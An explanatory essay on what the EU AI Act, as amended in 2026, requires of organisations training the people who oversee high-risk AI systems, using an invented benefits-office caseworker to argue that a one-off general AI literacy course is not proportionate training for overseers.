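# Proportionate AI literacy training for people who oversee high-risk systems

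## Who oversees high-risk AI systems and what AI literacy means

Public authorities, banks, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or urgent treatment. Some of these organisations assign a person, called an overseer, to check the system's output and to correct it or stop the system when needed. European Union law requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under a separate provision, organisations are expected to support AI literacy, a working understanding of AI and its risks, among their staff. Both provisions lead to training, and the cheapest option is a single general course for everyone.

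### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The EU amended its general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, a company that sells eligibility software to a benefits office is a provider, and the office is a deployer. If the office instead has the software built to order and runs it under its own name, it is both.

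People who oversee individual decisions usually work for the deployer. They did not build the system, and much of what they know about it comes from the provider's instructions for use, which cover its intended purpose and proper use.

A high-risk system is one that the Act places under its strictest duties short of a ban. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which reproduces the Act's list, groups these uses into eight areas. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also includes credit scoring, filtering job applications and remotely identifying people by their faces or other bodily features.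 It leaves out related uses that carry less risk, such as only confirming that a person is who they claim to be. The duties for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

An AI system's intended purpose determines its risk class, so a case handler in a benefits office can use several AI tools with different legal status. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies. A chatbot that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks, provided that the case handler reviews the information. So does a tool that translates applications from a foreign language. A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person makes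 the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for, and oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification.

### Four oversight roles

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a general definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person actively monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This definition covers people in quite different jobs.

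Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a "gate", because the process waits for a human contribution. If the decision goes out anyway, the person is a "switch", able to redirect or block a process that otherwise runs by itself. For example, a person who must approve an action before the system takes it is a gate. If the system instead acts unless that person vetoes the action within thirty seconds, the person is a switch, even though the screen may look much the same.

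A reviewer of individual recommendations accepts, changes or rejects each outcome the system proposes before anything reaches the person concerned. The reviewer has a say in every case, but this does not ensure that they use it. The EDPS describes a risk-assessment tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers retained the final decision but in practice frequently followed the tool.

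Baum and Laux would not count such a reviewer as an overseer based on the approval step alone. They reserve "human oversight" for the switch, and treat a person whose approval the process needs as part of that process. The Act's wording supports a broader use of the term. Article 14, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints, deals with the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". It warns of over-reliance, particularly where a system supplies recommendations for decisions that people take, and the reviewer's job is to take such decisions. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both positions, and regard the overlap as a problem that the design of the system and of the work has to solve.

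Monitoring a system that acts by itself is a different job. Another of the Commission's examples is a system that reads an application for social benefits, checks it against external databases and generates the decision. A monitor of such a system may never open most of the files. Baum and Laux point out that what the monitor can still prevent depends on timing. If the office holds back each day's decisions for review, the monitor can catch a wrong refusal before it takes effect. If the monitor reads the logs once a week, after the letters have gone out, the review can improve only later decisions. The monitor also has to look for patterns across decisions, because a sudden rise in refusals from one district may show up in the totals even when each refusal looks reasonable. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which one person monitors the system's technical functions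 in aggregate while doctors evaluate the individual outputs.

Some overseers have the power to stop the system. Article 14 lists this separately from the power to disregard or reverse a single output, and mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. Stopping an eligibility system delays every application in the queue, so an office may well reserve that decision for a senior official. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same error then needs a way to reach that official. People can also have a formal oversight role without any such power. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

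The reviewers' manager oversees the system indirectly. They decide how many cases each reviewer handles, receive the difficult ones and see which decisions applicants later overturn on appeal. Baum and Laux's account allows for this role, since a corrective intervention can target the human reviewer or the organisation of the work as well as the machine. A checklist on human intervention that the EDPS (2026) published in May also allows for it. According to a summary by DLA Piper, another law firm, the checklist covers whether an organisation has escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators and an analysis of causes after failures, none of which a reviewer working through a queue can provide.

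In a small office, one person may do three of these jobs. A larger organisation can divide them, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a control centre where each member of an oversight team has assigned responsibilities. For training, the work a person does matters more than their job title, because learning to judge single files does not teach someone to read a trend in refusals or to decide when to halt a service.

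### What AI literacy covers

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition covers providers, deployers and "affected persons", taking into account their respective rights and obligations under the Act, so it applies to a software company, a caseworker and an applicant alike. This breadth makes it much more useful for describing what a whole society ought to know about AI than for describing a job. It specifies no tasks or level of performance, and under the amended Article 4, organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

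Skill in using AI productively is different from AI literacy, though people often confuse the two. A caseworker who has learned to draft letters with a chatbot in half the usual time may still know nothing about how the eligibility system fails. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a brief for the European think tank interface, argue that corporate training mostly aims at productivity, whereas the law is concerned with whether people understand how systems fail and cause harm. They say staff can be good at prompting and still not recognise when a model's output is misleading.

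Professional expertise is different from AI literacy. An experienced caseworker knows which income counts towards a benefit and how to treat a self-employed applicant. Anyone overseeing an eligibility system needs this knowledge, because a person who understood the software perfectly but had never studied benefits law could not tell a wrong refusal from a right one. But a caseworker cannot tell from subject expertise alone where the system got an income figure, or which facts it never received. Nor does expertise prevent people from relying too much on the system's answer. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which radiologists of every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

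Competence to oversee is the demonstrated ability to do the oversight task to a stated standard. It draws on AI literacy and professional expertise, and it is specific to a particular system, with its own cases and controls. In their brief, Velasco and colleagues make it the top tier of a three-tier scheme of AI literacy. Everyone in an organisation needs the baseline tier, which covers what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and what the general risks are. Staff whose jobs require an AI system need to know that system's limits and how to verify its output. People who oversee high-risk systems must also recognise malfunction and know when and how to override. A record of awareness training is enough evidence for the baseline tier, but overseers need a documented assessment of their competence. The scheme is a proposal and has no legal force. Because it uses "literacy" for all three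 tiers, an organisation can report its staff as AI-literate on the evidence of the baseline tier alone. A separate term for competence makes it harder to present training attendance as the ability to oversee.

### Automation bias

Overseers are most often warned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It takes two forms. People may follow wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation system past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. They may also miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

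This difference matters for training design. The driver had contrary evidence in view and gave it too little weight, whereas the writer had no particular reason to stop at that word. The writer could have found the mistake only by reading the whole letter as if there were no spell-checker. Advice to treat the system's warnings with care would not have helped, because the spell-checker gave none.

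Overseers can also do harm by distrusting a system too much. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes both the habit of blindly accepting a system's suggestions and that of rejecting them on principle, and observes that human intervention sometimes makes outcomes worse. A caseworker who overrides every refusal corrects the wrong ones but also reverses the right ones. Overseers have to tell good outputs from bad, and a course that only makes them more suspicious doesn't teach them to do that.

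### The caseworker in the benefits office

In an invented example, a caseworker in a public benefits office decides on applications for unemployment benefit. The example closely follows one of the Commission's cases of a high-risk system, in which software analyses whether a person qualifies, for what period and for what amount, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. When the caseworker opens a file, the screen shows the application on the left and the recommendation on the right, to grant or to refuse, with the dates and the monthly sum. A confidence score, a one-line reason and a list of the databases the system used appear below the recommendation.

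The caseworker can confirm the recommendation, change the amount or the period, or reject it and write down why. The caseworker can also request documents from the applicant or pass the file to the team leader. No decision goes out until the caseworker has acted. The head of the office, not the caseworker, can switch the system off. An analyst follows the weekly refusal figures, and the team leader sets the number of files per day.

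Suppose the applicant is a warehouse worker whose contract has just ended. The system has added to her file the wages of another woman with the same name and date of birth, and it recommends refusal because her income appears too high. Her last payslip and the letter ending her contract are also in the file. If the caseworker follows this wrong advice and confirms the refusal, the applicant will have no benefit while she appeals, and her rent will come due in the meantime.

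Suppose that the wages are correct and the system recommends, with high confidence, a grant at the rate for a single person. The applicant mentions in an attached letter that her disabled brother has moved in and that she supports him, which would raise the amount under the office's rules. The form has no field for this, so the system took no account of it and flagged nothing. A caseworker who checks only what is on the right of the screen will approve too little each month. The EDPS says that a welfare eligibility system should detect unclear circumstances, such as undocumented hardship or conflicting income records, and refer them to a person. It also warns against assuming that systems will do so.

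A wrong approval can harm the applicant. The office may discover the mistake a year later and reclaim money she has already spent, leaving her with a debt she did nothing to cause.

All office staff take the same one-hour online course once, in their first month. It explains what AI is, which AI systems the office uses, how a chatbot can invent a fact, and how biased data can lead to unfair results. It also tells staff not to paste personal data into public tools. The course ends with ten multiple-choice questions, and the office records that the employee has finished. Its content is close to the baseline tier of Velasco and colleagues. It suits the receptionist and the finance clerk reasonably well, but it may not be enough for the caseworker. The course mentions the eligibility system only once, in a list. It does not explain how that system matches wage records to applicants, or include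 practice on a file with a wrong recommendation.

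## What EU law asks of overseers and of everyone else

Two duties in the AI Act affect the caseworker's training. Article 4 already applies and covers everyone who works with an AI system on the benefits office's behalf. Article 26(2) covers only the people the office assigns to oversee a high-risk system, and it starts to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. The table compares the two duties and includes both the old and new versions of Article 4.

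| | Article 4 until 26 July 2026 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers of any AI system | The same | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Whose abilities it concerns | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same | People who oversee the system |
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, "to their best extent" | Take measures to support the development of literacy | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
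| Level | "Sufficient", without a definition | No guaranteed level for any individual | "Necessary", without a definition |
| Start of application | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |

### How the general duty changed

Much of the old wording of Article 4 survives in the new version, and Osborne Clarke prints the two together. Providers and deployers must still take measures and consider what their people already know, the context in which they use the system, and the persons on whom they use it. A benefits office therefore has to consider that its applicants may have no savings, a concern that does not arise for an advertising agency using a drafting tool.

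The amendment changed what the measures have to aim at. The old Article 4 already imposed what lawyers call a duty of effort, which an organisation breaches by not trying properly, rather than a duty of result, which it breaches by not achieving the stated outcome. Organisations had to ensure literacy only "to their best extent". But the article also set a goal, a "sufficient level" of literacy, so an authority could ask whether a course was at all likely to bring a caseworker to a level sufficient for the work.

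Under the new text, organisations must take measures "to support the development" of literacy, which almost any useful course does to some extent. The added sentence about not guaranteeing a level also makes it easy for an organisation to answer a complaint that a particular employee understood very little.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) give their reasons for the change in recital 8 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Stakeholders had reported that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators add that organisations should treat AI literacy as a strategic priority regardless of legal requirements and sanctions.

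These reasons are more convincing for some organisations than for others. A shop with three employees and a translation tool could understandably find the old duty burdensome. That is a much weaker reason to relax training for people who review decisions about other people's income, and the recital does not discuss overseers. It also does not identify the data on burdens, and its description of the old duty omits the words "to their best extent", which makes the duty look stricter than it was. The appeal to strategic priorities is most convincing where training benefits the organisation itself. An employer has its own reasons to teach staff to draft letters faster, but less reason to teach them to catch a wrong refusal, because that mistake mostly harms the applicant.

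The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and removed organisations' duty altogether. The Commission and the Member States would only have had to encourage organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The final text, which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, keeps a binding duty on organisations. It also requires the Commission and the Member States to support organisations' efforts. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the Member States are represented, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

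National authorities were due to start supervising Article 4 in early August 2026, days after the new wording took effect. They therefore had little or no opportunity to establish what "sufficient" meant for a caseworker or anyone else under the stricter version, which had applied for almost eighteen months.

### What the Commission expected training to cover

The Commission's questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, are the most detailed official account of Article 4. The Commission published them on 7 May 2025, according to the National Law Review, so they explain the wording before the amendment. The Commission does not appear to have revised them since. They remain useful because organisations must still consider the same factors and because some answers also deal with Article 26.

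The Commission sets out a minimum in four steps. An organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI, including how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and their opportunities and dangers. It should consider whether it develops AI systems or only uses systems developed by others. It should consider how risky its systems are, and what employees need to know to deal with them and reduce that risk. Finally, it should build its training on this analysis, taking into account what different people already know, the sector, the purpose of the system and the people it affects.

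The office's one-hour course covers the first step quite well but does little for the third, because it leaves out how the eligibility system goes wrong. So the course probably fell short of the Commission's minimum for the caseworker under the general duty, even without considering Article 26.

The Commission's other answers show how much it expected training to vary. It says that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should learn about specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to invent facts. A person who reviews a system's output needs skills "targeted as to the system they are using". The Commission would normally treat someone with a degree in AI development as AI-literate, but the organisation should still ask whether that person knows its own systems and their risks, and what else they might need, such as legal knowledge. Contractors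 need the same skills as employees for the same task, so the office would still need to consider training if it outsourced its reviews.

The Commission also says that Article 4 does not require organisations to measure what employees know or to have a certificate. The article imposes no particular format and no special requirements for sectors such as health care or finance. An organisation could therefore comply with the old Article 4 without testing anyone, and the new wording makes this even clearer.

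The Commission considers that, under Article 4, relying on an AI system's instructions for use or asking staff to read them may in many cases be ineffective and insufficient. It is firmer about Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that the staff who deal with them are sufficiently trained to handle them and ensure human oversight. For this, it says the instructions are "not sufficient" and further measures are necessary, so giving a caseworker a manual is not enough. The Commission does not say which further measures would be enough, and a general course is arguably one. The best argument against relying on such a course is that the Commission describes the purpose as training staff to handle the system, which a course that does not cover that system can hardly do.

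National authorities, not the Commission, decide on enforcement, and they may read the articles differently.

### Whether Article 26(2) demands a result

Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling them to understand its limits and override its output. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, the provider is responsible for clearly displaying the wage records that the system used, and the office using the system is responsible for finding someone who can recognise a wrong record.

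Article 26(2) requires a person to be competent when the deployer assigns them oversight. Unlike under Article 4, taking measures towards competence is not enough, and there is no equivalent of "to their best extent". Suppose the office sends its caseworker on a well-regarded course, but afterwards the caseworker still cannot tell when the system has matched an applicant with someone else's wages. The office has probably satisfied Article 4, since it supported the development of literacy. If it then assigns the caseworker to review recommendations, it has assigned oversight to someone without the competence that Article 26(2) requires.

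On this reading, Article 26(2) imposes a duty of result, but the required result is a competent overseer rather than a correct decision in every case. A hospital that must employ qualified surgeons does not break that rule whenever an operation fails. Similarly, a competent caseworker may occasionally miss a wrong refusal without putting the office in breach. But if a caseworker misses most wrong refusals, that is evidence that they were never competent.

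The duty can also be read more leniently. The article sets no error rate, syllabus or qualification for judging what is "necessary". A deployer can therefore argue that it made a reasonable judgement about what its overseers needed, and an authority that accepts this argument would be assessing effort after all. The Commission's summary of Article 26 supports the deployer's argument, because it refers to staff who are "sufficiently trained" and does not mention competence. The Commission also notes that sanctions must take account of whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, so a serious effort can reduce the penalty even if it does not prevent the breach.

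The text still favours the stricter reading. Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately, and if a completed course always proved competence, the word "competence" would add nothing. Under Recital 91 of the Act, the persons concerned should have the competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, to fulfil their tasks properly. So an overseer may need a level of literacy that Article 4 does not guarantee to anyone. A deployer cannot rely on the sentence about not guaranteeing a level, because it begins with "This obligation" and refers only to the obligation in Article 4(1). No court appears to have decided the question, which is unsurprising because the duty does not yet apply.

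Article 26(2) does not mention a test, so an office does not break the rule simply by not holding one. But if it never checks anyone's competence, it may not know whether it is complying. Suppose two caseworkers have taken only the one-hour course. One spent five years correcting wage records by hand and notices at once when the system has confused two people. The other joined last month and has never seen such an error. The office may be complying with Article 26(2) for the experienced caseworker and breaching it for the newcomer, but it cannot tell which is which because their training records are identical.

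An overseer can be competent without being checked, but a deployer that never checks is guessing whether it complies, and would have little to show an authority that asked how it chose its overseers. The Commission's statement that nobody has to measure employees' knowledge concerns Article 4, so it does not help such a deployer. The law leaves the method of checking open. A deployer could use a practical test, have a supervisor watch the caseworker handle real files, or compare past decisions with the outcomes of appeals.

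### When the duty applies and to which systems

The amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their content. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include eligibility for benefits, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. In recital 40, Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Those reasons mainly concern providers, who need standards to build and assess their systems. The delay also covers benefits offices, which do not need a technical standard to find out whether a caseworker can spot a wrong refusal.

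For many systems, the Act's requirements start later still. Under the amended Article 111(2), when a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if the design then changes significantly. On this wording, a bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 could remain outside Article 26(2) indefinitely. In practice providers update such systems, and a significant design change would end the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

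Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market or entered service there, so it can also cover units installed later. If a provider lawfully sold its eligibility system to one city in 2027, a benefits office elsewhere could install the same unchanged model in 2029 and still be exempt. Its caseworkers might then review the system's recommendations until August 2030 before Article 26(2) required the office to ensure they were competent. The office may prepare them earlier, and data protection rules on human review apply in the meantime.

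The amendment also added Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products. The Commission can do this only if the EU legislation on the product already gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. It must specify the products, the requirements and the extent of each limitation by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision by objecting.

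If the Commission found that the rules on medical devices already contained equivalent requirements for human oversight, the maker of an AI system that reads scans might follow those rules in place of parts of Article 14. The hospital's duties under Article 26 would not change, because Article 2(13) covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The hospital would still need competent people to oversee the system, although the maker might give it different information about what they have to do. The benefits office would be unaffected, since Article 2(13) concerns products and not the uses listed in Annex III.

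For machinery, however, the deployer's duty disappears from the Act. The amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of Annex I for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 26 is not one of them. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 that reflect Article 14, among others, but its instructions from the Act do not mention Article 26. A factory that oversees an AI safety component in a machine will therefore have to look to other law, such as workplace safety law, for what its operators must be able to do.

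### Penalties for the two duties

Article 99(4) of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the obligations it lists. The list includes deployers' obligations under Article 26 but not Article 4, and the amendment added other obligations without adding Article 4. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendment extends this rule to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps.

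National authorities could still penalise infringements of Article 4, as the Commission confirms in *AI Literacy*. Article 99(1) requires Member States to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, and these can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The Commission adds that a penalty might be more likely where there is proof that a lack of appropriate training led to an incident. The size of the penalty depends on national law and could differ considerably between countries.

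People may also sue an organisation for damages if they believe its failure to comply with Article 4 harmed them, as in a case the Commission describes. Any such claim rests on national law, since the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The new wording probably makes these claims harder. An applicant who lost her benefit could once have argued that the caseworker's literacy was insufficient, but she would now have to show that the office took no proper measures to support it.

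Some large technology companies are an exception. The amendment gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, sole responsibility for certain systems, including many built by the same company that developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can impose fines on the scale of Article 99(4) for any infringement within its responsibility, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". For example, a company might build a recruitment tool on its own model and use it to hire its own staff. If the company took no measures to support the AI literacy of the staff using the tool, it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for breaching Article 4. Another employer that bought the same tool would remain under national supervision and face whatever penalty its country provides.

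Article 99(8) leaves it to each Member State to decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. A public benefits office that assigned an incompetent overseer might therefore face a substantial fine in one country and none in another. For the public sector, the higher ceiling on fines for breaching Article 26 may matter less than the prospect of appeals, court cases and orders to correct its practice.

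An organisation can still use the difference in penalties to decide where to spend its training budget. The EU-wide fine concerns the competence of a fairly small group of overseers. A uniform course for all staff mainly addresses the duty that is more weakly worded and, for most deployers, carries the less certain penalty.

### Guidance still to come

What both duties require in practice now depends largely on guidance. For Article 4, that guidance would come mainly from the Board's recommendations. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that Member States presented their work on AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. It mentions no recommendations. The Board expects to meet again in early March.

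Recital 8 names two frameworks that the recommendations might draw on, the Digital Competence Framework for Citizens and a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary education. Both are for a far broader audience than the people who review eligibility decisions, so recommendations based on them would probably suit a general course better than training for overseers. More specialised frameworks may follow, because education ministers asked the Commission in November 2026 to work on AI literacy beyond primary and secondary schools (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work*). The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) presents the ministers' conclusions as education policy for citizens at every stage of life. The conclusions do not change employers' duties under the Act.

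The Commission already has a collection of AI literacy practices, which it gathered through two surveys, according to the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu. The collection predates the amendment and differs from the practical examples of how to comply that the new Article 4 requires. The Commission says in *AI Literacy* that copying a practice from the collection does not create a presumption of compliance, and that publishing a practice does not mean the Commission endorses it.

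Guidance on Article 26 would matter more to the caseworker. The Act originally required the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, and the amendment added Article 26. In these guidelines, the Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. The guidelines could explain what "necessary competence" involves and whether a deployer should check it. Member States must take them into account in their rules on penalties. The Commission does not seem to have published them by late November 2026.

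The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that they will become a benchmark for national authorities, although they are not binding. Guidelines on Article 26 would probably have a similar influence, so offices have reason to keep their training plans easy to revise.

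Article 27 requires public bodies and certain other deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights and to report the results to the national market surveillance authority before they start using it. The assessment must cover how they implement human oversight. This duty also applies from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment, which deployers will have to use once it is final. The Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and asks for deployers willing to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems.

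## What makes training proportionate to the role

Until the Commission explains what "necessary" competence means, a benefits office has to decide how much training its caseworkers need. The usual answer is a "proportionate" amount, but that can mean that training matches the risk of the work, that it passes a general test in EU law, or that a small organisation can afford it. An office that confuses these meanings can justify too little training, for example by treating its small size as a reason to ignore a serious risk.

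### Three meanings of proportionality

In the AI Act's rules on oversight, proportionality mainly means matching oversight to risk. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider builds these measures into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. In its May 2026 checklist, the EDPS similarly calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, while lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that public authorities may face stricter requirements than private companies. On this reading, proportionality can increase the amount of training as well as reduce it.

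EU law also has a general proportionality test, which courts use to review measures by the EU institutions and by Member States applying EU law. Courts consider whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well, and whether the measure's burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. The European Parliament and Council of the EU used similar reasoning in July 2026, when they banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. They accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defended it as closely tailored because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people.

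Courts would not normally apply this test to an employer's choice of training, but the same questions are useful for planning a course. A course that does not help caseworkers find wrong recommendations is unsuitable, even if it is cheap. A week of training about wage records would be unnecessary for the office's receptionist, however good it was.

Proportionality can also mean easing the burden on small organisations. In recital 6 of the amending law, the legislators note that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and that slightly larger ones face similar administrative burdens. They see a need for the Act to work proportionately in practice and for targeted support. This concern is reasonable. Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to be a particular problem for small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department, and think it could hamper their use of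 AI.

These meanings can conflict. Suppose a recruitment agency with six employees uses a high-risk system to rank job applications. The overseer should be well prepared because of the risk to applicants, but the agency's size is a reason for relief. Article 26(2) has no exception for small deployers, and recital 6 allows relief only if it safeguards the Act's level of protection. The agency's size therefore justifies simpler training, for example using practice cases from the provider and keeping shorter records, but it doesn't justify accepting an overseer who cannot recognise a wrong ranking, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job whatever the agency's size.

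### What should raise or lower the requirement

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for their automated decision systems. Its 65 risk questions cover, among other things, effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. These questions are a good starting point for deciding on training, but the tool rates systems, not the people who oversee them. Its listed risk areas do not include how easily a reviewer can see a mistake or what the reviewer already knows.

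More training is justified when a missed error would do serious or lasting harm. For example, someone wrongly refused unemployment benefit may be evicted before they win their appeal, and winning it will not undo the eviction. The number of people at risk matters too. If one fault can affect thousands of applicants, it is worth teaching every caseworker to recognise it. Someone who can stop the whole system also needs more preparation than someone whose mistakes affect one file at a time.

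A more autonomous system usually needs stronger oversight, but that does not always mean more training for the people who review individual cases. When a system issues decisions automatically, delaying them long enough for someone to review them may help more.

Training is most useful when the evidence of an error is available but easy to overlook. The applicant's letter about her disabled brother is an example, because the caseworker can read it but has to know that the system did not. Training adds little when an error is obvious, and almost anyone will notice a recommendation that contains a sum of €90,000 a month. It also adds little when the error depends on a fact that appears nowhere in the file, because there is nothing for the caseworker to find.

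Other safeguards can lower the requirement if they catch the same errors. A simple formula shows how. Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations a year and a share *e* of them is wrong. Overseers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, which is their detection rate, and later safeguards correct a share *s* of those they miss. The number of wrong decisions that remain is:

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*)

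A hypothetical office receives 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 3% are wrong. If caseworkers catch half of the 300 errors, they miss 150. If appeals correct a third of those, 100 wrong decisions remain. Training that raised the detection rate from 50% to 70% would reduce that number to 60. In an office with a tenth of the volume and the same rates, the number would fall from 10 to 6, which might justify less spending. This calculation does not include how severe each error is, or the harm caseworkers do by rejecting correct recommendations.

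It also assumes that appeals correct all kinds of error equally well, which is unlikely. People appeal when they know something is wrong. An applicant who receives slightly too little each month may never find out, so the office should not rely on appeals to catch underpayments.

The Canadian questionnaire gives safeguards limited weight. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about risk reduction can deduct 15% from its raw risk score. Given the tool's score ranges, this deduction can move a system down at most one of the four levels. This limit is sensible because having a safeguard on paper doesn't show how many errors it catches.

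Finally, a course can leave out what an overseer already knows, provided the office checks that knowledge and does not simply count years of service.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, organisations can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. To reduce this risk, an office can write down its assessment of these factors before choosing a training course.

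### The argument against a one-off general course

The case against relying on a one-off general course for overseers has three premises:

1. The preparation overseers need varies with the risk and the system, but a one-off general course is the same for everyone.
2. Oversight requires skill with a particular system, and a general course does not teach that skill.
3. Role-specific training teaches more of that skill at an acceptable cost.

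If all three are true, a one-off general course by itself is not proportionate training for an overseer. It could still be proportionate for the receptionist, and it could be a useful first part of the overseer's training.

Nothing in Article 14(3) requires every part of oversight, including training, to vary with risk, so uniform training is not necessarily disproportionate. An organisation could give everyone the same course and respond to higher risk in other ways, such as adding a second reviewer or reducing the number of files per day. But these measures still depend on people who can recognise an error. A second caseworker who does not know how the system confuses two people's wages may miss the same mistake as the first. The case against the general course therefore depends mostly on whether it gives overseers the skill they need.

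Much of this skill is probably specific to the system. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends training reviewers to recognise when a system could be wrong and to know how often it might be. The caseworker can learn from a general course that AI systems make mistakes, but not how often this eligibility system adds the wrong person's wages to a file, or where on the screen to look.

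This premise is hardest to defend for experienced professionals. A caseworker who has spent twenty years calculating benefits may already recognise most wrong recommendations, and might need only a general warning against relying too much on AI. Some useful skills also apply to more than one system. Langer and colleagues suggest that overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning, which an organisation could teach to people who use different software.

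The objection shows that some overseers need little training, not that they need a general course. If the experienced caseworker already knows benefits law and the common errors in wage records, an hour on how the new system matches records would probably help her more than an hour on what AI is. Still, a general warning might make people check more carefully, and that might help with any system. Whether it does has to be tested. A course could improve the detection rate without covering the eligibility system at all, so its contents alone can't show whether it works.

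A different objection to the claim about cost is that the money may do more good in system design. Suppose the eligibility system displayed the employer and address behind each wage record, and flagged records that might belong to someone else. Every caseworker, including new hires and those who had forgotten their training, would then have help with every file. Langer and colleagues describe training as one part of oversight design, alongside the technical system and working conditions. They also note that measuring which design works best takes considerable expertise and often several studies.

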